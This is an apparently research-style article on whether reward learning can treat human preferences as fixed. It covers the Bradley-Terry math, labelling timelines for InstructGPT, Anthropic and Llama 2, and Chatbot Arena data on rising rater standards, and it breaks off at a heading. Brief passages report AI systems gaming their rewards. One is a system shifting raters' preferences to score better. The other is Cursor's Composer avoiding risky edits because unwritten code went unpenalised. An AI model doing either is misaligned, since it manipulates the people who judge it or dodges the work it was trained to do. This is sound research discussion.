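# When treating human preferences as fixed is a harmless approximation in reward learning

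## What does reward learning assume about preferences, and when is that harmless?

Reward learning methods train an AI system on people's judgements of what it does, instead of on a goal that a programmer writes down. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare answers, a statistical model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the predictor scores highly. In nearly every version of reward learning, developers train the system as if one unchanging preference function had produced all the judgements and would still hold when the public uses the finished model. This is the stationary-preference assumption. It is literally false, because people change their minds, but whether it does any harm depends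 on how much their preferences change and on what the developer does with the judgements.

### How ratings become a trained model

Researchers first tried the approach at scale in 2017, on Atari games and simulated robots. The now-familiar version for language models came with OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three training steps. First, the team hired 40 contractors after a screening test and fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked several model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Third, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement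 learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the scores its answers got from the reward model, with no person rating them. The team writes that the resulting model reflects the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

Developers limit how far training on the scores can change the model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they optimise under a KL constraint, a penalty that grows as the trained model's answers move away from those of a reference model, usually the one from the first step.

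The link between a comparison and a number comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write x for the prompt, a and b for two answers, and r for the reward. The probability that a rater prefers a to b is

$$p(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a user asks how vaccines work, and raters choose between a three-sentence answer and a three-paragraph one. If both answers have the same reward, the formula predicts an even split. If the longer answer's reward is one point higher, 73% of raters should pick it, and if it is two points higher, 88% should. Training reverses the calculation and estimates the reward gap from the raters' choices. If 70% picked the longer answer, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, about 0.85. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning,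 describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It exploits the fact that the problem "maximise reward, minus the KL penalty" has an exact solution, which one can rearrange to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give the result as

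$$r(x,a) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, τ is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a term that depends only on the prompt. Z cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so a developer can put the expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train on the comparisons in a single stage. Because DPO keeps this formula, it also leaves out whatever the formula leaves out.

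### The missing time index

The Bradley-Terry formula contains a prompt, two answers and a reward function. It contains no date, so a rating from January and a rating from December carry equal weight as evidence about the same r. Son and colleagues count stationarity among the assumptions that the formula brings with it, and they write down the version that drops it:

$$p(a \succ b \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,t) - r(x,b,t)\big)$$

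Here, t is the time at which the rater chose. The ordinary formula is the special case where r doesn't change with t. Fitting the general formula requires a date on every rating and a limit on how much r can change over time. Without that limit, last month's ratings wouldn't help predict this month's. Son and colleagues fit it by giving older ratings less weight.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the long vaccine answer in January and 40% prefer it in December, with equally many ratings from each month. The true reward gap between the long and short answers is +0.85 in January and −0.41 in December. When the ratings are pooled, 55% favour the long answer, and the ordinary formula fits a gap of +0.20, which has the wrong sign for December. Training then magnifies the error, because in the exact solution above, a reward gap multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by the exponential of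 the gap divided by τ. At τ = 0.1, the value Son and colleagues used in their language-model experiments, the pooled ratings make the long answer about seven times more likely, relative to the short one, than it was in the reference model. The December ratings alone would have made it nearly 60 times less likely.

Some changes in preferences don't affect the trained model. The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' scores, so if raters become harder to please and mark both answers down by a point, the gap and the trained model stay the same. The raters' absolute judgement (whether an answer is good enough) has changed, but their relative judgement (which of two answers is better) has not. A developer who trains on comparisons can ignore this change, but it can matter when training on thumbs-up buttons or star ratings.

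### Noise, drift and influence

Raters disagree about the same two answers, and one rater may judge the same pair differently at different times. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and differences over values among the things that shape a label. The variation is large. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) puts the agreement between people and reward models at roughly 60 to 75%. Rater noise here means the part of this variation that has no lasting direction. Averaging many ratings reduces this noise. If the true split on the vaccine answers stays at 70 to 30 all year, a sample of 100 independent ratings will typically miss it by four or five percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point.

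Preference drift is a lasting change in what people prefer, such as the fall from 70% to 40%. Collecting more ratings does not help, because it only makes the pooled estimate of 55% more precise, and that figure describes neither month. The definition covers any cause. Son and colleagues mention new information, social influence and changes in who is doing the rating. In that last case, the average can change even if no individual has changed her mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an equally broad account, in which a person's "cognitive state" changes, including beliefs and emotions as well as tastes.

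Influence is the part of the drift that the AI system itself causes. Carroll and colleagues measure it against the way preferences would have evolved if the system had done nothing. Suppose that without any AI assistant, the share preferring the long answer would have fallen from 70% to 60% because more people read on their phones. With an assistant that has padded its answers all year, the share falls to 40%. The drift is then 30 points, and 20 of them are influence. Nobody observed the world without the assistant, so the 60% figure appears in no dataset. Influence is not always a fault. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people may be most of the value of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot.

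These distinctions can be hard to see in the data. Undated ratings in which 55% favour the long answer could come from a population with a steady 55 to 45 split or from the swing between January and December, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit is the same either way. Son and colleagues therefore say that standard methods treat drift as label noise. A robotics thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), describes a self-driving car that slows down to cooperate with other traffic, which may frustrate its user. In a similar situation later, she prefers the car to stop others from merging in front. The car's behaviour changed her preference, and a method that learns from one comparison at a time treats the change as noise.

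### What "harmless" has to mean

Take one set of ratings and train two models on it, one under the stationary-preference assumption and one without. Judge the answers of both by the preferences that count. The assumption is harmless if the first model does about as well as the second:

$$V_c(\pi_{\text{without}}) - V_c(\pi_{\text{with}}) \approx 0$$

V is the average reward of a model's answers, and c marks whichever preferences we decide to count.

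The comparison is with a model that someone could train. Son and colleagues use a stricter standard in their theory, measuring the distance from the best possible model, but part of that distance comes from having too few ratings and would remain even if preferences never changed. Their experiments are closer to the definition above. They trained Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, with ordinary DPO and with their time-aware variant, then checked how often each version ranked held-out pairs of answers correctly. With weak or no drift, the two performed equally well. Assuming fixed preferences was therefore harmless in those settings, though all the drift was simulated.

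The subscript c is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer collects all its vaccine ratings in January, when 70% favour the long answer, and releases the model in December, when 40% do. Judged by January's preferences, the assumption does no harm. Judged by December's, the model favours the less popular answer. If support rises to 60% the following June, the unchanged model matches the majority again. So "harmless approximation" has no definite meaning until we specify which date's preferences to judge by.

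Carroll and colleagues argue that mathematics may not be able to determine which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should follow. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. They compare eight rules for choosing which preferences to use, including the person's initial preferences, her preferences at each moment, her final ones, and those she would have had without the system. All eight have flaws. Some reward the system for influence that the person may not want, and others are so cautious that in many settings they only allow the system to do nothing.

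Ratings depend on when people give them, even over a few days. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it ends, and again when a related event occurs, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Over two weeks, eight participants produced 182 conversations, 71 of them with a second rating. Participants mostly revised their trust downwards (p = 0.045), and they attributed their revisions more to checking sources and revisiting their options than to the passage of time. The sample is very small, and the team calls its findings exploratory. Still, most of us would side with the second rating because the rater knew more by then, a reason that supports later ratings only when the rater has learned something in the meantime.

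Most technical work on drifting preferences targets the latest ones. Son and colleagues evaluate their models at the current time step, after all the training ratings. The statistical methods they build on, which use sliding windows, restarts or discounts on old data, are also designed to track present preferences. This seems sensible when the change comes from outside the system, since present preferences are the closest available guide to what the model's users will prefer. Even then, as Son and colleagues acknowledge, users get a model fitted to their past preferences. I would be much less comfortable with this convention where the system caused the change, because a system can then score well by changing the preferences of the people who judge it.

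### The arguments on each side

The two arguments for treating preferences as fixed both concern a single round of rating and training. The three arguments against it concern repetition, length and the growing ability of the models.

1. The labelling window, the time between the first and last rating in a training set, is too short for preferences to move much.
2. Whatever movement does occur is small beside rater noise, so a developer gains little by modelling it.
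3. Errors build up across model generations. Developers retrain on new ratings from people whose tastes earlier models have helped to form, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that repeatedly refining the reward creates a "coupled evaluator-policy feedback loop".
4. Longer interactions give a system more room for influence. If training counts rewards many steps ahead, changing the user early on can pay off later.
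5. More persuasive models cause more influence, so an approximation that did no harm with weak models may fail with strong ones.

Explicit defenders of the assumption are hard to find. Lambert and colleagues distinguish the stated premises of RLHF, which they call assumptions, from the unstated ones built into common practice, which they call presumptions. Their presumptions include the idea that shifting preferences do not undermine reward functions. This idea easily goes unmentioned. For example, the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) names two key assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, neither of which concerns time: that only reward differences matter, and that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c).

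Most of those who name the assumption that preferences are fixed are critics of it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues write that current practice "implicitly treats preference as static". *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects that datasets from one point in time have to serve needs that keep changing. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) objects that one person's criteria shift with experience and context. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert writes that human preferences "constantly drift". In an accompanying lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he adds that they drift both during and after labelling, which he calls a problem for the habit of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

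*From Approximation to Emergence* comes closest to a defence when it calls the Bradley-Terry model a "local approximation" and says it is useful because it gives a simple loss. Carroll and colleagues, who criticise the assumption, also grant that it is convenient. But convenience doesn't establish whether preferences stay stable for long enough. The two supporting arguments in the list are therefore best read as arguments a practitioner could make, rather than ones attributed to a particular author.

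## How much time passes between a rating and the model's use?

The first argument for treating preferences as fixed is that a training run is too short for people to change their minds. This argument treats four periods as one. The first is the labelling window, when people give their ratings. The second is the gap between rating and training, which may last years when developers reuse ratings from earlier projects. The third is the optimisation run, in which an algorithm adjusts the model to raise its scores. The fourth is the period of use, which continues long after training ends.

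When a user reads an answer, the age of any rating behind it is

$$t_{\text{use}} - t_{\text{rating}} = \underbrace{(t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{rating}})}_{\text{rest of the labelling}} + \underbrace{(t_{\text{release}} - t_{\text{end}})}_{\text{training and testing}} + \underbrace{(t_{\text{use}} - t_{\text{release}})}_{\text{time in use}}$$

where t_end is the date of the last rating. For a rating from the developer's own project, the first term is at most the labelling window. For a rating from an old public dataset it can be several years. The optimisation run is only one part of the second term.

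### The optimisation run

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained the chat version of the model with 200 to 400 iterations of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each iteration on the largest version took about 330 seconds, so a full run took roughly 18 to 37 hours, and few people change what they want from a chatbot in that time.

A change in raters' preferences during the optimisation run would hardly matter, since nobody rates anything during it. If every rater changed her mind on the first evening, the reward model would give the same scores the next morning. The length of the run matters only because it adds to the delay before release. The Llama 2 figures are three years old, but even a two-month run would only make every rating two months older. The claim is therefore true of the optimisation run, but people's opinions have the least chance to affect the result during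 that time.

### The labelling window

The early papers on language models are vague about when people gave their ratings. Ouyang and colleagues give no start or end date in their section on data collection for InstructGPT. But the labelling spanned more than one version of the model. Most comparisons showed answers from models trained only on demonstrations, and some showed answers from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

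*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes three sets of ratings from Anthropic's first large project. Its description gives a duration only for the third. The first set came from conversations with an early model and contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness. The second contained 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 for harmfulness, and for this set an early reward model picked the best of several candidate answers (usually 16) before the crowdworkers saw them. The third contained 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, which the team gathered over about five weeks while replacing the model roughly once a week.

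Each week the team added the new comparisons to all the old ones, weighted them all equally, and trained a new reward model and a new assistant. By the end, the five weeks of fresh ratings made up 19% of the helpfulness data. Suppose 70% of the earlier raters had preferred a long answer about vaccines and only 40% of the later ones did. The pooled figure would be 64%, much closer to the old figure than the new one. A developer that retrains weekly but keeps all its old ratings therefore doesn't get a model of this week's preferences.

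Meta followed a similar schedule for longer. It collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model.

Whether five weeks or three months is short enough depends on how fast judgements of the same answers change. If the vaccine example's 30-point fall between January and December were steady, it would amount to about 3 points in five weeks and 8 points over Meta's three months. Pooling equal-sized batches of ratings roughly halves the error, because the average rating then dates from the middle of the window. The remaining error of about 4 points over three months would be tolerable for most purposes. However, the pace in this example is invented, so it doesn't show how large the error is in practice.

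The people giving the ratings can also change during the window. About 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's data when the team first reviewed their work, and in a group that small, a few arrivals or departures can shift the average. Bai and colleagues say that they did not keep the pool constant and that its quality probably improved. They also noticed that crowdworkers saw smaller differences between some of the older models than in a previous experiment. They attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but add that the workers' expectations may have risen because they had mostly been talking to better models in the meantime. If so, the labelling window was long enough for Anthropic's own models to change its raters' expectations.

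Less is known about later projects. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their alignment data, finds nothing in Meta's work after Llama 2 on how the company used human preference data in fine-tuning, so outsiders can't work out how old the ratings behind a newer model were.

### Ratings from earlier projects

Meta combined its own 1.4 million comparisons with 1.5 million from public sources, including Anthropic's data from 2022 and a set of judgements on summaries that OpenAI published in 2020. Meta first used the public data as a stopgap while it collected its own ratings. It then kept the public data because it saw no sign that it made the reward models worse and thought it might help them generalise.

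This is some of the best practical evidence that reusing old ratings does no harm, but it is hard to know how much the ratings' age affected the result, because the public sets also differed from Meta's in subject matter, raters and rating instructions. Some of the ratings could have been out of date, and the extra variety could have made up for it. To isolate the effect of age, Meta would have needed old and new ratings of the same kind of answer, collected in the same way.

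Researchers still train on Anthropic's data from 2022. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used it to turn ten language models into reward models. They measured how well the models distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones using ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With text alone, the models stayed below 0.74. When Oprea and Bâra added signals such as the answer's length and whether it was a refusal, the best result rose to 0.84.

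These ratings were about four years old, but the scores don't show whether their age matters. The test comparisons came from the same dataset as the training comparisons, so a high score means that a model predicts the preferences of crowdworkers in 2022 well. The scores would be the same even if people in 2026 preferred the opposite answer in half of the cases. Any test that uses the same old ratings as the training has this problem. Oprea and Bâra were also doing research rather than building a product, so their choice of data doesn't show that commercial developers still rely on ratings this old.

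Old datasets are also hard to correct for age. Oprea and Bâra represent each record as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, with no date. Son and colleagues, whose time-aware method needs dates, simulated drift by labelling some of their data with two reward models, switching from one to the other suddenly or gradually.

Some developers replace many of the human ratings with ratings from an AI system that follows written principles. Oprea and Bâra cite Anthropic's Constitutional AI as the method that introduced this step for assistants. An AI rater can work through a dataset far faster than 40 contractors, so the labelling window can shrink to almost nothing. But the ratings still reflect past preferences, because the principles record what their authors wanted when they finished writing, and the AI rater interprets words like "respectful" according to its earlier training. The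 principles' authors can revise them and have the AI system rate everything again, which is easier than asking people who gave ratings in 2022 to redo them.

### Stale outputs and stale preferences

Old ratings can fail even when nobody's preferences have changed. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon's translation services faced this problem when the company upgraded its translation models. Human editors had corrected the output of the older systems. Each correction amounts to a comparison, because the editor preferred the corrected sentence to the original. Collecting new corrections for every new model would cost too much, so the team tried to train a newer model on the old ones.

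The newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, already produced translations that were better than the corrected ones in most respects. The corrections were useful on a few points where the model was weak, especially Amazon's preference for conversational rather than formal language, but ordinary DPO could not use them. Dhaipule and colleagues trained on 24,000 corrected English-to-Hindi translations and had an AI judge test the results against seven quality standards. The share of sentences that passed all seven changed by −0.4 percentage points, well within the variation between test runs.

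Their own method, StalePO, tends to make both the original and the corrected sentence less likely, the original more so, rather than pushing the model to imitate the correction. It also penalises the model if its own initial translation becomes less likely, and a further penalty limits changes at the level of single words and word fragments. With all three parts, the share of sentences that passed every test rose by 14.9 points, and professional translators found a gain of 13.8 points on a smaller sample. The gain from English to Turkish was 4.6 points, but human translators did not check it.

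In the paper's formal definition, the standards of quality stay the same, and a dataset becomes stale because the model now produces better answers than those in it. Even if people's preferences were fixed, the old comparisons would still mislead ordinary training. So when a model trained on old ratings does badly, that doesn't necessarily mean people have changed their minds.

The Amazon case is less clear-cut because the old corrections sometimes use a formal Hindi word for "enter" where the company's style guide now requires a version of the English word. Dhaipule and colleagues think this happens because editors fix a sentence rather than translating it afresh, so much of the old system's wording survives. They support this by showing that 55% of the corrections were closer to the old system's translation and 24% were closer to the new model's. Their explanation is probably right, but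 the formal word would also appear if Amazon had preferred formal language at the time and later changed its preference.

A developer could tell stale preferences from stale outputs by showing the old pairs of answers to new raters. If the new raters make the same choices, the preferences have lasted and only the outputs are stale. If they disagree with the old choices more than raters usually disagree with each other, the preferences have probably changed. The developer would then need to collect new judgements, even of old answers, or give old judgements less weight. If only the outputs are stale, giving old ratings less weight would throw away information that is still correct, such as Amazon's preference for conversational Hindi.

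Anthropic and Meta ran weekly cycles because their older ratings covered outdated answers. *Llama 2* explains that each new version of the model produced different answers, and a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it has seen. Bai and colleagues wanted more comparisons between very good answers, which their early models rarely produced. To test whether this helped, they trained two assistants on the same number of comparisons, one using only the first set and the other using equal shares of all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. Its ratings covered better answers but were also newer, so the experiment can't rule out some contribution from changing preferences. The better answers are the more likely explanation, because answers had improved a great deal over the project.

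### Retraining within hours

Some AI products are now retrained almost continuously on their users' behavior. Cursor makes a code editor with an AI model called Tab, which suggests what a programmer might type next and handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Cursor said it releases new versions of Tab throughout the day and trains them on which suggestions users accept or reject. ZenML, which keeps a database of case studies on deployed language models, reports a turnaround of one and a half to two hours. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

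In 2026 the company extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which they collect reactions to the current version, convert them into rewards, update the model, test it and release it. Most reactions arrive within an hour of a suggested edit. They report that in a comparison with live users, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

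Preferences would have to change extremely fast for five hours to matter. At the pace of the vaccine example, they would shift by 0.02 percentage points. However, the stated reason for the short gap, as at Anthropic and Meta, is to keep the outputs fresh. Jackson and colleagues want to train the same version of the model that produced the data, because learning from another version's behaviour is harder and makes it easier to reinforce a habit too strongly.

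The short cycle doesn't remove every old preference from the model. Each update adjusts the existing weights, so the effects of earlier feedback can remain after users have changed their minds. The rules for converting reactions into rewards can also be wrong or out of date. At one point Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing would have kept falling if the team had not noticed and changed the reward. This problem was unrelated to users' tastes, and faster feedback alone would not have fixed it. Frequent retraining also gives a system many more chances to respond to changes it caused. Whether errors build up from one model to the next is a separate question.

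### Time in use

Cursor contrasts its approach with that of most other providers, which it says train on static datasets or the ratings of paid labellers and release new models only every few months. If so, people use a typical model for at least a few months before its replacement arrives, and some continue afterwards. An open model such as Llama 2 has no natural end date, because anyone can download and keep it. Son and colleagues were still using Llama 2 in experiments in 2025, two years after its release.

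When someone used Llama 2 a year after its release, a rating from the first weekly batch was at least 15 months old, not counting the time Meta spent on testing. The optimisation run took at most a day and a half of that time, or about a third of one percent. The table applies the pace of change in the vaccine example, 30 points in 11 months, to the documented time spans.

| Span | Example | Length | Change at that pace |
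|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation run | *Llama 2* | 18–37 hours | about 0.1 points |
| Full feedback cycle | Composer (Jackson and colleagues) | about 5 hours | 0.02 points |
| Labelling window | last of three datasets (Bai and colleagues) | about 5 weeks | 3 points |
| Labelling window | *Llama 2* | about 3 months | 8 points |
| Reused ratings | Anthropic's 2022 data (Oprea and Bâra) | about 4 years | too long to extrapolate |
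| Time in use | a model one year after release | 1 year | 33 points |

At this pace, a 70% majority for the long answer would disappear after about seven months. The claim that preferences have no time to change is therefore safe for optimisation runs and for feedback cycles of a few hours. It is reasonable for a labelling window of a few weeks, and somewhat less so for one of three months. If the ratings are several years old, or people use the model for a year or more, a short training run does not show that preferences stayed the same. Defending the assumption in those cases requires showing that the preferences in question are stable. This may well be true of a preference for correct arithmetic, but it is much less likely for a preference about tone.

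Ratings made after a model's release don't exist when it is trained, so a time-aware model trained on the same data would usually also fall out of date as preferences change. Treating preferences as fixed therefore causes little of the harm from these later changes. Most of that harm comes from leaving the model in use without checking whether people still want what it learned, and the developer can fix this only by collecting new judgements and retraining or replacing the model.

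## How fast do judgements of the same AI answers change?

The rate of change in the vaccine example is made up, but votes on Chatbot Arena provide a real rate to compare it with. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Picking a winner is a relative judgement and "both are bad" is an absolute one, so the site collects both kinds from the same people in the same months.

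*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies 1,260,967 votes that visitors cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that did not change during that time. Visitors rejected both answers more and more often, but in 2024 their choices between the models showed no trend.

### Holding the models still

Users may complain that a chatbot has got worse because the company altered the model or because they have come to expect more. Companies do update models without changing the product's name, so complaints alone can't separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only votes on frozen pairs, in which both models stayed the same. Some models were dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, which vendors offer as unchanging, and others were open models with a single public set of weights. The team compared votes only within each of the 2,231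 frozen pairs, so the arrival of better or worse models on the site could not create a trend by itself.

The prompts and answers were still new each time, so votes on a frozen pair of models can change because of the voters, harder prompts, or changes to the website.

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple threshold model. Write q for the quality of an answer as the voter sees it, and r for the quality an answer needs before she accepts it:

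$$\text{both bad} \iff \max(q_a, q_b) < r, \qquad \text{otherwise she prefers } a \text{ if } q_a > q_b$$

Suppose a voter rates the short vaccine answer at 5 and the long one at 6. If her threshold is 5.5, she votes for the long answer. If the threshold rises to 6.5, she votes "both are bad", although she still thinks the long answer is better. She also votes "both are bad" if her threshold stays at 5.5 but she reads more closely and marks both answers down by a point. The vote doesn't show whether her threshold rose or she read more closely, and Chen and colleagues call a voter "pickier" in both cases. The Bradley-Terry formula does not include the threshold.

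### Harsher verdicts, steady ranking

The table gives the average monthly change within frozen pairs, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The stronger model in each pair is the one with the higher Bradley-Terry rating over the whole period.

| Outcome | Average | Monthly change, May 2023 to August 2024 | Monthly change, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 (0.18) | +1.91 (0.23) |
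| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 (0.14) | −1.96 (0.16) |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 (0.22) | +0.05 (0.29) |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 (0.13) | 0.00 (0.13) |

The extra rejections replaced decisive votes, as the threshold model predicts. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, while the stronger model's share changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction, at 95% confidence. The rise is also visible without a regression. Rejections rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

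At 1.71 points a month, absolute judgements would shift by about 2 points during a five-week labelling window, 5 points in three months and 21 points in a year. The 2024 data are consistent with relative judgements changing by at most a quarter of a point a month in either direction, or about 3 points in a year. The vaccine example assumed that relative judgements fell by 2.7 points a month, about ten times that maximum rate.

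The ranking was less steady in 2023. During the first months, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell as far as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below. This fall doesn't show in the overall trend of +0.13 because 92% of the votes date from 2024. A 9-point fall would matter to a reward model, because the Bradley-Terry reward gap shrinks by more than half when a majority drops from 67% to 58%. Chen and colleagues note that the early figures rest on few votes and a small set of early models, so the fall may not reflect a change in preferences. Still, the good evidence for stable relative judgements covers less than eight months.

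As standards rise, some voters who would once have picked a winner reject both answers, so a shrinking share of the comparisons shows which answer the voter prefers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the stronger model's share of wins unchanged only if the lost comparisons would have split the same way as the remaining ones. They suggest asking every voter to pick one answer, even if they would reject both, and to judge separately whether each is acceptable, which would remove the problem.

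### The same voters became harder to please

The verdicts could have become harsher because the voters changed, for example if enthusiasts came first and sceptics later. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers whose votes spanned at least a month. Within the same identifier, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Among votes more than a month apart from the same identifier on the same pair of models, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though with a standard error of 0.68. The identifiers come from network addresses, so some probably cover several people.

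Voters who joined later also started with higher standards. A voter's first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that she first appeared. By August 2024, first votes were 11.6 points harsher than in May 2023. A developer should therefore expect drift even if it keeps the same raters, and replacing them with new people would not restore the old standard.

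Seeing one excellent answer did not make voters harsher in the next round. From the voter's point of view, the site chose models at random, and the strength of the models in one round had almost no relation to the verdict in the next. Chen and colleagues think people judge against a standard that they build up slowly from all the AI they have used. This would explain the newcomers' verdicts, since they could have used better models elsewhere. But the log doesn't record anyone's other AI use, and the average quality of the site's models rose almost linearly over time, so the team can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

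### Could harder prompts explain it?

Visitors may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. LMSYS, the organisation that ran the site, had a language model use the same criteria throughout to tag every prompt for features such as complexity and domain knowledge. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for these tags, for the prompt's language, and for code and mathematics, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with no follow-up questions, it was 1.30 points a month.

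The log contains no prompt text, so the prompts may have become harder in ways the tags missed. Chen and colleagues calculate that such hidden features would have to be 36 times as important as the recorded ones to explain the trend. That figure depends on how much of the variation in votes prompts could explain in principle. Under a much more generous assumption, the hidden features would only have to be 2.7 times as important, which makes this explanation harder to rule out.

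The website's battle page changed too, going through 56 revisions. Counting only the trends between one revision and the next, the rise fell to 1.03 points a month. A company could also have given a frozen model new instructions or a new length limit. This is less likely for models whose answers kept a stable length, and among those the rise was 1.16 points. The trend was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points, and statistically significant in 27. The direction is therefore much more certain than the exact pace, and harder prompts may account for some of the rise.

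### Re-anchoring

Across all models on the site, frozen or not, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. That share doesn't show how much the models improved. An average model from the end of the period would be expected to score 78% against an average one from the beginning.

More recent Arena data moved the other way. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) puts the rejection rate for contests between the site's top 25 models at roughly 17 to 20% before reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering), about 12% after OpenAI's o1, and about 9% in the latest period. Models may have begun to improve faster than standards rose, or standards may have levelled off. Because the models and prompts both changed, we can't tell from the falling rate which happened.

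Chen and colleagues studied 18 frozen models, each with many votes over at least four months. For each model, they used only the pairs that did not include it to estimate how much harsher verdicts became each month, then subtracted those changes from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, and only three models still had a significant upward trend.

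In re-anchoring, a developer keeps some fixed references in the stream of ratings, measures how verdicts on them change, and corrects the other ratings accordingly. This works because most of the drift is common to all the models. Voters may not have caused that drift, since prompts that became harder for every model would produce the same pattern. A set of saved prompts and answers would be a stricter reference because it also holds the task fixed.

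### What this means for training

The stationary-preference assumption can hold for people's relative judgements and fail for their absolute ones. The reward models behind InstructGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2 were trained on comparisons, and DPO uses them too. Thumbs-up buttons and star ratings collect absolute judgements. Cursor's training signals are closer to absolute judgements, because a programmer who accepts or rejects a suggestion usually sees only that suggestion. But Cursor retrains every few hours, so a drift of 1.71 points a month would have almost no time to build up.

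Absolute ratings cause the most trouble when a developer pools ratings of different models from different dates. Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers get a thumbs-up in January. By July the developer has a better assistant, whose answers would have got 88% from the January raters. If standards have risen by ten points in the meantime, about six months' worth at Arena's pace, the new answers get only 78%. A reward model that learns from the pooled ratings will then tend to favour the older, worse answers. Raters who saw both answers side by side would prefer the new ones. Re-anchoring would also reveal the mistake, because July raters would approve only 70% of the saved January answers. (Arena measures how often people reject both answers in a pair, so approval of single answers may drift at a different pace.)

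If the developer had collected equal numbers of ratings for both assistants in each month, the higher standard would have lowered approval of both by similar amounts and left their order unchanged. The error arises because the date of a rating is linked to which assistant's answers are being rated, which is hard to avoid when each new model replaces the last.

Adding absolute votes to a comparison method can make its scores sensitive to changes in voters' standards. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), which predicts how models would rank on a particular prompt, uses Arena's "both are bad" votes by adding a fictitious bad model with a score of zero. The lower two real models score, the higher the predicted probability of a "both are bad" vote. This gives scores an absolute meaning that ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack, but if voters become pickier, an unchanged model will score lower on later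 votes than on earlier ones.

Correcting for higher standards isn't always right. Chen and colleagues point out that if users' needs have really grown, a measure of satisfaction should reflect that, and they recommend reporting both the corrected and the current figure. For training, re-anchored ratings are suitable if the developer wants to know which answers are better, and recent uncorrected ratings are suitable if the developer wants to know which are good enough for today's users.

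### What a steady ranking can hide

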